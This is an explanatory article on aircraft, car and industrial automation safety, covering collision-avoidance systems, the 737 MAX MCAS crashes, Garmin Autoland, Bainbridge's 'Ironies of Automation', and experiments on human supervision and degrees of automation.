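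Testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. In service, AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both pages are undated, so the total may now be higher. AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to ground collisions and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of them. The count of saves leaves out needless recoveries, which the rule would also have to take into account. Still, a brief unwanted climb is far less serious than a pilot's death. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy also plans to fit the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

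### Advice to climb or descend

TCAS deals with a similar danger, a collision with another aircraft, by giving advice. About once a second, it queries the transponders of nearby aircraft. It works out each one's distance from the delay in the reply and reads the altitude from the reply. It then estimates the time left by dividing the distance by the closing speed, pessimistically assuming that the two aircraft are heading straight for each other. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, gives the time thresholds for issuing an instruction, which rise from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 seconds above 20,000 feet.

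Time alone would give late warning of an aircraft that is drifting slowly closer, so TCAS subtracts a safety factor from the distance d before dividing:

time left = (d − D²/d) / closing speed

Above 20,000 feet, D is 1.1 nautical miles. For two airliners closing at 900 knots, the correction hardly changes the threshold, which is about 8.9 nautical miles. At a closing speed of 36 knots, the correction increases the threshold from 0.35 to about 1.3 nautical miles.

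If the aircraft are also too close in altitude, or soon will be, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to change or hold vertical speed. To choose one, it models a climb and a descent at 1,500 feet per minute, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react. It normally picks the direction that leaves more vertical space, and then the mildest instruction that leaves enough. If both aircraft have TCAS, they exchange messages so that one goes up and the other down. The system rechecks every second and can strengthen or reverse the instruction.

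How well TCAS's advice works depends on how closely the pilot's behavior matches its model. Suppose a level aircraft above 20,000 feet receives a climb instruction 35 seconds before its closest approach to another aircraft. A pilot who starts climbing after five seconds gains about 710 feet, more than TCAS's 600-foot target at that height. A pilot who starts after 15 seconds gains about 460 feet.

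Pilots often fall short of the model. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a EUROCONTROL study, examined 1,176 advisories from 12 months of radar data on the busiest European airspace. Compliance varied with the type of advisory and the method of scoring, and in the worst cases pilots flew only a third of advisories correctly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by the international federations of pilots and controllers (IFALPA and IFATCA), draws on EUROCONTROL's findings and puts correct responses at 38% and manoeuvres in the opposite direction at 34%.

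Part of the shortfall comes from the strictness of one of the two scoring methods, which checked the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory. A pilot who takes the expected five seconds to react, and then changes vertical speed at the expected rate, needs 8.1 seconds to go from level flight to the required descent. The second method allowed for this. Radar updates every four seconds also made the timing less precise. Even so, pilots frequently failed to follow climb and descend instructions, however long these lasted, and the aircraft ended up closer together when pilots didn't follow them.

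The study did not look for the reasons, but rarity is probably one. The radar data contained 1,256 first advisories in more than nine million flight hours, or roughly one every 7,000 hours, so a pilot flying 700 hours a year might wait a decade for one. Many advisories are also unnecessary, because TCAS has no information about what the pilots intend. If an aircraft is climbing fast towards a level 1,000 feet below another, TCAS can issue an advisory even though the pilots are about to level off.

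#### The collision over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, lists 71 deaths. Both aircraft had working TCAS, and the two systems had issued compatible instructions.

The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. As its crew began to do so, TCAS told them to climb. One of them pointed this out, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. According to the journalist Learmount, the controller repeated the order to descend seven seconds after the TCAS instruction, which may have persuaded the crew to keep descending. The 757's crew had meanwhile obeyed their own TCAS instruction to descend, so both aircraft were descending. Twenty-eight seconds after the first climb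 instruction, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster. The aircraft collided eight seconds later.

The investigators named two immediate causes, quoted in FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. Air traffic control did not notice the conflict in time, and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller instead of TCAS. Current guidance in IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM* requires pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even when it conflicts with an instruction from air traffic control.

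Engineers also worked on TCAS itself, which must detect when one aircraft is not following its advice and, if necessary, reverse the instruction it gave the other. European observers had found weaknesses in this part of the logic, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes how its staff helped test a correction proposed in 2004. A later version of TCAS, compulsory in Europe for larger turbine aircraft since December 2015, has better reversal logic.

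#### Letting the autopilot follow the advice

Under the same guidance, pilots should disengage the autopilot before following an advisory. On many newer Airbus aircraft, however, if the autopilot is already engaged, it flies the manoeuvre TCAS chooses, and a pilot doesn't have to start it. The pilots can disconnect the autopilot at any time.

The balance of risks favours letting the autopilot follow instructions from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, without waiting for the pilot. EUROCONTROL expects most of these manoeuvres to move an aircraft no more than a few hundred feet from its cleared path, so a needless one does little harm compared with a mid-air collision. At Überlingen, where two aircraft collided in 2002, autopilots following the TCAS instructions would have steered them away from each other. A manoeuvre could bring an aircraft near a third one, although TCAS can handle several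 threats at once.

Airbus also offers a gentler function that prevents some false alarms. When TCAS has alerted the pilots to nearby traffic but has not yet given an instruction, the autopilot slows the climb or descent as the aircraft approaches its chosen altitude. This makes TCAS less likely to predict a collision that would not have happened.

### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) shows how automatic action can itself create danger. The 737 MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those of older 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It activated only in manual flight with the flaps up, and pilots were never supposed to notice it.

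MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two sensors for this, but MCAS used only one on any flight, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it in normal flight. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, compared with 0.6 degrees in Boeing's original design. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but if the sensor still read high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

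On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 from Jakarta. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew didn't know it existed. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault, cut off electrical power to the stabiliser and landed safely. They didn't know about MCAS either, but they had recognised that the stabiliser was moving when it shouldn't.

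Boeing's safety case depended on pilots doing this within about four seconds. In a 2020 report, the US House transportation committee disclosed that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. In terms of the rule, Boeing had treated F as small because it expected pilots to correct a needless manoeuvre. The harm from such a manoeuvre therefore depended on a human response that automatic action is supposed to make unnecessary.

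Telling pilots about MCAS did not fully solve the problem. Boeing had already told airlines about it when Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019. When a false reading activated MCAS, the crew cut power to the stabiliser's motor as instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser with the back-up hand wheel. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

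Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cleared a redesign in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree too much. It acts only once for each real rise in the angle of attack, and it cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up with the control column.

### An emergency landing with the pilots awake

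Garmin's Autoland takes full control of a small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically, for example after the cabin has lost pressure and the aircraft has made an emergency descent. It chooses an airport by weighing factors such as runway size and weather, flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. The FAA first certified it in 2020. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counts only one recorded use in a real emergency.

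On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland engaged by itself, flew the aircraft to an airport near Denver and landed it safely. On the way, it broadcast that the pilots were incapacitated, but they were not. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that both had put on oxygen masks at once and then decided to leave the system engaged. Their company said the situation was complex and that they were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned.

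The choice worked, but it went beyond the assumptions behind the system's approval. Automatic landing systems on airliners have two or three copies of critical equipment and must meet a target of no more than one catastrophic event in a billion flight hours. Garmin argued for a less demanding standard because an aircraft with nobody able to fly it will probably crash. When r is close to zero, even an imperfect machine is a great improvement. Two conscious pilots with oxygen have a much higher r, and one successful landing is not enough evidence to tell whether the same machine is better or worse than they are.

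Because the pilots left Autoland on, they also had to supervise a system that Garmin had designed for passengers. One of them said over the radio that they could speak only on the emergency frequency. The flight manual did not mention that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again, which a supervising pilot would want to know well before reaching the runway. Controllers had a false report about the crew's condition. Garmin is reconsidering some of its assumptions, and the FAA began an investigation.

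### Brakes that act after the warning

Cars provide a large comparison of warning and acting against the same hazard, which aviation mostly lacks. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without collision-avoidance systems. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than similar cars with neither system, and cars that warned and then braked did so 50% less often. The gap was wider for crashes with injuries, which were 20% less frequent with warning alone and 56% less frequent with warning and braking.

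For every 100 crashes expected without either system, 73 still happened with warnings alone and 50 with warnings and braking. Braking seems to have prevented almost a third of the crashes that warnings alone did not. Many of the systems were optional extras, and people who pay for safety equipment may drive more carefully, so the figures are less reliable than those from a randomised trial. A much larger American study in 2025, by a partnership of carmakers and the government, found a similar benefit, with emergency braking reducing these crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015–17 and by 52% in those from 2021–23.

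A car that brakes without waiting for the driver will sometimes brake when nothing is in the way. In 2022 NHTSA began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of such braking, and it widened the inquiry to about 3 million vehicles in 2024. The complaints can't show how often this happens, because most drivers never file one and some may misjudge what the car was responding to. But false braking is clearly more than an annoyance, because it risks a rear-end collision.

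The American rule on emergency braking, which NHTSA issued in 2024, covers both failing to brake and braking needlessly. It gave carmakers until September 2029 to make new light vehicles avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour (100 km/h), and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. In its two tests for false activation, the car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars, and must not brake hard for either. Passing these tests doesn't show how often a car will brake needlessly on ordinary roads, which are far more varied.

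### Why MCAS failed where the others worked

All these systems act without approval, so autonomy alone cannot explain the MCAS crashes. One difference is that Auto GCAS and emergency braking step in when the person has almost no time left to prevent a crash. The Lion Air pilots were flying a controllable aircraft when MCAS created an emergency they had to solve in seconds.

How much confirmation a system needs before it acts depends on the harm it can do when it is wrong. Some cars brake on the evidence of a single camera, which is tolerable because mistaken braking soon ends and usually does little damage. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly on one bad reading, and Boeing had increased the force of each push without adding a second sensor as a check. The redesign addressed both the system's power to push the nose down and its reliance on one sensor.

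An override is useful only if the person can recognise the problem and operate the control in time. F-16 pilots can override Auto GCAS, and an Airbus pilot can disconnect an autopilot that is following TCAS. The 737 MAX also had an override, but the Lion Air pilots hadn't been told about the system they needed to stop, and the Ethiopian pilots found that after using the override they couldn't turn the manual trim wheel. Operators also need to be told what a system will do next and what it cannot do, which would have mattered to the King Air's pilots if their landing had gone badly.

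Auto GCAS and emergency braking also divide the work unusually, with the person flying or driving and the machine watching for mistakes. Auto GCAS can compare a flight path with a map of the ground for thousands of hours without getting bored. The pilots of the King Air ended up in the reverse position, watching a machine fly. Airline pilots are in that position for most of a flight, and so are drivers using partial automation.

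## Why supervising is harder than it looks

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that supervising a machine is often harder than doing its work. It looks easier because on most days the supervisor has nothing to correct. Her paper dealt mainly with industrial plants but included some examples from aircraft.

She argues that a designer who thinks of operators as slow and unreliable will automate as much as possible. But designers make mistakes too, and their mistakes can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. The operator is also left with whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and often nobody has asked whether those tasks suit a person or fit together. The remaining tasks are monitoring the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

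### Taking over with faded skills

An operator who takes over must be able to control the process by hand. In studies that Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a plant's output to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target. The sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without practice, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may control the plant like a beginner.

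Operators also usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, and one who is out of practice can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own last correction. Bainbridge concluded that the job calls for more skill and a lighter workload than average, but automation makes that skill less likely.

*Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute by Barry Strauch that reuses Bainbridge's title, compares her argument with later accidents. Strauch had worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board and had helped investigate several of them. In one, the captain of a cruise ship and his deputy entered the wrong sea conditions into its automatic navigation system, and the ship began to wander. To silence the alarms, they raised the limit on its steering, which allowed it to wander further, then left the bridge to the second mate. When the turns grew,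 the mate switched to manual steering, but the corrections made each swing larger until the ship leaned 24 degrees. The accident injured 298 of the 4,454 people on board. Bainbridge had predicted this kind of swinging, although not knowing the settings may have hindered the mate more than any loss of skill.

Knowledge fades as well. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by operating it and seeing what happens. A classroom course can't replace that practice. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack this experience. Researchers have since measured some loss of skill among airline pilots.

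Automation can also hide a weakness the operator had from the start. Strauch describes the captain of a turboprop that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994. The captain had failed two qualifying flight tests, passing each on the second attempt, and usually let the autopilot fly instrument approaches. On the last flight, in cloud and snow, the autopilot held the correct path but did not control the speed, which fell until the aircraft stalled.

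### Losing track of what is happening

Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. They also worked out what was likely to happen and what they might need to do about it. Someone who must take over from a machine in a hurry has had no such preparation.

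Researchers now call this kind of knowledge situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Losing it contributes to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people do a task more slowly or less well by hand after a machine has been doing it. Endsley and Kiris studied this problem in 1995 by having people choose car routes with help from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. Some people made every decision themselves, others approved or could veto the system's choices, and others left the decisions entirely to the system. The expert system then failed, and the researchers measured how long people took to make decisions without it.

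Slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A passenger can similarly watch every turn of a journey and still be unable to drive the route the next day. People using the automation had noticed about as much of the information as those working by hand but had understood less of what it meant, which made inattention or reduced feedback less likely explanations.

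In slides from 2000, Endsley divided the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that the system has failed and then understanding its state. The decision times relate mainly to understanding. On detection, Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people controlling a system by hand noticed failures better than people monitoring an automatic controller. For example, a person steering by hand can feel a car pull to one side, while someone watching an automatic system steer has to see it.

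If passivity is the problem, leaving people some of the decisions should help. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored that idea with intermediate levels of automation in a more dynamic task, and later reviews have pooled many such experiments. But when designers leave people more to do, the automation saves less work.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

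Monitoring is hard even for someone who never has to take over. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed targets during long watches. He asked people to watch a blank dial for two hours while a pointer moved around it, one step each second. Occasionally the pointer jumped two steps, and the observer had to press a key. People missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this fall in performance the vigilance decrement.

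From this research Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch something that hardly changes for more than about half an hour. Mackworth's figures are less absolute, since the observers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps in the second hour. But missing one fault in four is a poor record for a safety check. Faults may also be rarer in real work than in laboratory studies, where, according to Grier (2003), people typically have to report 2% to 5% of events.

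Researchers still dispute why people's attention lapses when they monitor a system. One explanation is that monotonous tasks lead people to withdraw their attention and respond mindlessly. Grier argues that watching is hard work and that the effort wears people down. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, suggest that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the workload is low. The right design for a supervisor's job depends on the cause. If the problem is too little work, the supervisor needs more to do, but if it is effort, extra work could make things worse and the supervisor needs a break. Under any of these explanations, relying on unbroken attention would be unwise. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary on research in psychology and neuroscience, calls such attention fundamentally impossible.

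Bainbridge wanted automatic alarms, rather than operators, to monitor the system. But someone then has to notice when an alarm has failed, and operators are no better at that than at monitoring the system itself. Making them keep a written log doesn't solve this either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Complacency and sensible neglect

Vigilance experiments usually give people one thing to watch, whereas a supervisor often has other work too. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied 40 people in a computer flight simulation over four half-hour sessions. They controlled the aircraft by hand and managed its fuel while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either low or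 high, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

When people had other tasks besides watching the system, those whose system had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose system's reliability kept changing. The researchers saw this as the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. When watching the system was the only task, people detected its failures very efficiently, whatever its reliability, so those who missed failures in the busier version must have been attending to something else.

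Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that calling people complacent blames them for missing signals when the fault may lie in the system's design. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their objection with approval. A person with several things to watch has to neglect some of them some of the time, so a missed signal does not by itself show that the person was watching badly.

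In an invented example, a pilot flying by hand also glances once a minute at a gauge that a machine is monitoring. Each fault shows on the gauge for ten seconds, and the machine misses one fault every 1,000 hours. The pilot sees only one in six of the faults the machine misses. Glancing every ten seconds would catch them all, but the pilot would look away from the flying six times as often. At either rate, the pilot makes 360,000 glances for each fault caught. More glances are worthwhile only if missing a fault is more than 360,000 times as bad as looking away from the flying for a moment. That may be true of a fault that could destroy the aircraft, but is unlikely for a minor one.

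To show that operators were complacent, researchers need an estimate of how much checking the machine's reliability warranted. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides one for a flight simulation of this kind. In the model, the best pattern of glances was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently. But these people became more efficient over time, when they should have become less efficient if the reliable automation was making them complacent. The result supports the finding that they monitored poorly but casts doubt on complacency, the usual explanation.

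Before calling anyone complacent, investigators who find a missed signal should therefore ask how often a sensible person would have looked. The label is easy to apply, and Aerossurance reports that British rail investigators who reviewed accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005 found "complacency and over familiarity" classed as a factor in 75% of them. An employer can learn little about what to change from a factor assigned to so many cases.

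Telling supervisors to try harder is also unlikely to work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The designer and the employer have more influence, because they decide how long a fault stays visible and how much other work the supervisor has. This doesn't excuse a supervisor who completely stops watching something that could kill people.

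### Checking a machine that decides better

Bainbridge thought that one part of the job would be impossible even for a supervisor who stays alert and looks at everything. If a computer can follow fully specified rules faster than a person, and take more factors into account, the person can't check in real time that it is following them correctly. A pilot with five seconds to act on a TCAS instruction, for example, can't redo the calculation behind it. The supervisor can only judge whether the computer's decisions seem acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, human judgement is a weak test of its decisions.

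The argument is strongest where a good decision and a bad one look alike until it is too late. In other cases, checking a result is much easier than producing it. A driver could not match the calculations of an automatic steering system, but can see that the car is drifting out of its lane. So supervisors can catch some gross errors in work they could not do as well themselves, if the errors become visible in time to correct them.

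The job can also be unpleasant, because it combines boredom with heavy responsibility. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual. Running the plant by hand would have kept the operators in practice.

### Bainbridge's remedies

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are cheap and simple to stop. This removes the need for a hurried takeover, but doesn't help an aircraft in flight, and a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger. A process that can't simply stop and may fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If none is available and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, the process should not be built. When failure is a little slower, operators can gain time by using manual responses practised until they require little thought.

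To preserve those skills, she suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. They would use the real controls and stay familiar with the plant. But manual control is less precise than the automation, and managers may refuse to allow it. Strauch notes that the airline whose Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013 discouraged even occasional manual flying, and that no general rule set a minimum amount. Operators would also be practicing the task under normal conditions, and when they have to take over, a fault may have changed how the controls respond.

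Operators can practice unusual situations in simulators. A crude simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic and more expensive one. Nobody can program a fault that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than particular responses. Operators who intervene only once in ten years don't get the practice at work that daily alarms would give them, so the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training. Bainbridge called this perhaps the final irony.

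A 2010 pipeline rupture near Marshall, Michigan, shows that training and alarms can both fall short. Alarms sounded in the control room almost immediately, but for more than 17 hours the operators attributed them to a gap in the flow of oil. They twice turned on the pumps to close the supposed gap, which forced more oil out through the break. The supervisors they called in accepted this wrong diagnosis. The leak released more than 800,000 gallons. Strauch reports that the operators had trained on simulators, but that the training had become routine and left them unprepared for the rupture.

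Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until it can no longer compensate. In 1985 a Boeing 747 lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit and disconnected, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The pilots regained control only shortly before the aircraft would have hit the sea. A warning that the autopilot was making unusually large corrections could have alerted them while the aircraft was still flying steadily.

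This suggestion requires the least attention from the supervisor of all those she makes, because the machine reports its own difficulty. It works only if the machine can detect that difficulty. The cruise control that kept following car A after car C had cut in was acting on its sensor readings, so it had no failure to report.

### What remains unsolved

Strauch concludes that Bainbridge's problems are unlikely to go away as long as automatic systems can fail in unexpected ways, because the public and regulators will want a person available. He adds a newer problem, that designers provide more functions than operators need or their training can cover. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration reported that pilots often taught themselves to use the automation during ordinary flights. Strauch calls for research into how many functions a system needs, how to show operators the cause when several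 alarms go off at once, and how to maintain operators' skills while they use automation.

Accidents chosen to illustrate an argument can't show how often the problem occurs, and Strauch acknowledges that serious accidents in aviation, refineries and nuclear power have become rarer. He credits this partly to more reliable equipment and better training. Bainbridge's argument is compatible with this improvement, because automation can prevent many accidents and still leave people badly placed to deal with the ones that remain.

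In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that the field has treated variation in human performance as a defect and tried to remove it through training, procedures, design and automation. Yet systems work largely because people adapt to conditions that designers did not foresee. The paper cites a study of operating theatres with new monitoring equipment, where staff went through an elaborate set-up before each operation to get a display that let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The staff came to call this the "normal" screen, although the machine did not show it by default.

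Bainbridge had seen part of this problem. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. But the criticism applies to much of the evidence about supervisors, because experiments count the faults people miss and seldom count the trouble they prevent by departing from the plan. Hollnagel and Dekker do not count this either. Adaptation can also do harm, as it did when the cruise ship's officers raised the steering limit to silence an alarm. Hollnagel and Dekker themselves want variation kept "within acceptable limits", which somebody still has to set.

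## Whether more automation makes failures worse

Bainbridge's argument is about what happens when a machine takes over a job. Several psychologists have since argued, more precisely, that the more of the job the machine takes over, the better routine work goes and the worse people cope when the automation fails. Christopher Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

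The reasoning is that when a machine does more, the person has spare attention and uses it for something else. Workload falls and the whole job goes more smoothly, but the person knows less about the automated part and gets less practice at it. If this is right, designers can use the degree of automation to predict how people will perform, as supporters of the four-stage scheme hope.

### Pooling 18 experiments

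In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested the claim with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The experiments used different measures, such as the time taken to find a fault or the accuracy of a decision, and few reported effect sizes. The team therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by performance, and gave tied ranks to conditions that did not differ significantly.

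They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It compares every possible pair of conditions. If the more automated condition always did better, tau is 1. If it always did worse, tau is −1, and a value near 0 means that there is no consistent pattern. The formula, with a correction for ties, is:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / √(pairs not tied on automation × pairs not tied on performance)

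Suppose an experiment compares three aids, and people do equally well with the first two but worse with the most automated one. People do worse with the more automated aid in two of the three pairs, equally well in the third and better in none, so tau is (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2), or −0.82.

The team averaged the results across experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p-value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
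| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Manual performance after the automation stopped | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, but the evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the costs. The tests were one-sided, meaning they could detect only an effect in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values for manual performance and situation awareness, to about 0.06 and 0.10, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The team also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor situation awareness, so that result partly reflects performance.

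Ranks also discard the size of an effect, which a designer needs to know. Suppose that extra automation saves one minute on every routine task but adds 50 minutes whenever the machine fails. It then saves time overall if the machine fails on fewer than one task in 51. Tau can show that a benefit and a harm both exist, but not which is larger.

### Where the costs begin

The team also looked for features shared by the experiments with the clearest trade-offs. Six experiments compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also selected an action. In these, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a failure. The team concluded that the drawbacks appear mainly when automation selects actions as well as analysing information. People remember things better when they produce them themselves, so choosing each action may keep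 operators ready to manage without the machine.

This boundary differs from the line between advising and acting. A ground-proximity display is on the safer side of it. TCAS is on the riskier side because it chooses a manoeuvre, even though it only advises the pilot to fly it. If the finding is right, an advisory algorithm can leave its users less prepared for a failure once it starts telling them what to do.

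However, the figure of −0.90 rests on very little evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured how people performed after returning to manual control, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. In one of them, the drop in performance appeared elsewhere.

### Running a life-support system

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) ran that experiment and reported it in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a remote space capsule. The system kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits until something broke, such as a valve. The student then had to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the 60-second repair. Students also had two side tasks, one of which was to record the carbon dioxide level every minute.

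The students were in four groups of 14. One group had no aid. The second had an aid that diagnosed each fault, the third had one that also listed the actions to take, and the fourth had one that also carried out those actions once the student approved. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last of five 40-minute blocks, and the three aided groups used their aids in the middle three.

With the aids, correct diagnoses rose from between 81% and 86% in the first block to about 100%. Students with the aid that carried out actions ordered the right repair after an average of 20.9 seconds, compared with about 28 seconds for the other two aided groups. All three aids gave the same diagnoses, so the faster students apparently checked them less before accepting them. For the most complicated faults, they also completed fewer of the steps needed to verify a diagnosis.

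When the aids were gone, all three groups could still diagnose faults as accurately as before, but they differed in manual control. Students whose aids had only diagnosed faults or recommended actions kept the oxygen level within limits better than they had in the first block, presumably because of practice. Those whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse than before. The difference was only just statistically significant, and Manzey and colleagues describe the signs as weak, but the result makes sense because these students had missed practice in the skill that the aid had taken over.

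In this experiment, the loss of skill came from automating the carrying out of actions rather than their selection, one stage later than the meta-analysis suggests. The results have the same pattern of ranks as the three imaginary aids above, and they entered the meta-analysis as a tau of −0.82. A much larger loss of skill with the same ranks would have received the same score.

The experiment also tested what happens when an aid is wrong. The experimenters had warned the students that the aids could make mistakes and told them to check each diagnosis. Near the end of the fourth block, each aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Six of the 14 students with the diagnostic aid followed the wrong diagnosis, as did seven of those whose aid recommended actions and five of those whose aid carried them out. In the group without an aid, only one student misdiagnosed the same fault. Students with an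 aid were clearly more likely to get the diagnosis wrong, but the aid's level of automation made no significant difference.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so failing to check was not the main reason for these errors. The students who caught the error had spent longer on each reading when the readings conflicted with the diagnosis, while those who missed it had looked at the readings as quickly as usual, apparently without taking them in.

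Even the most automated aid in this experiment waited for the operator's approval before acting. An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, with an older version of the same simulation, compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. According to Manzey and colleagues, people with the second aid did better after a complete failure, possibly because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. The veto period gave them a fixed time for checking, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. The meta-analysis includes two papers by Lorenz's group, and their results for manual performance point in opposite directions. The experiments therefore leave it unclear whether people recover worse from the failure of an algorithm that acts than from the failure of one that recommends.

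### Results from professionals

Most of this evidence comes from students who had learned a task a few hours earlier. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and that those four give little support for the lumberjack effect. In one, routine performance got worse with more automation. Two others found no significant differences. The fourth, by Sarter and Schroeder, tested airline pilots and found better routine performance with more automation, but the meta-analysis includes no recovery figure from it.

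Those results are weaker evidence against the effect than they may seem. The experiment in which routine performance got worse had only six participants, and one of the two that found no differences had three in each condition. Experiments that small would detect only very large effects. Sarter and Schroeder also found something like the predicted loss in performance. Their pilots flew in a simulator in which ice formed on the wings or tail, with an aid that either only identified the kind of icing or also recommended what to do. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the loss was greater when it recommended actions.

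*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) describes a more realistic test. Eight crews of licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole plant. They followed procedures with a computer system set to one of four degrees of automation, from doing none of the work to doing most of it. In each scenario, a relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to stop the plant from losing coolant. With more automation, the crews' measured situation awareness went up, the opposite of the prediction. Their workload and their handling of the failure did not change significantly.

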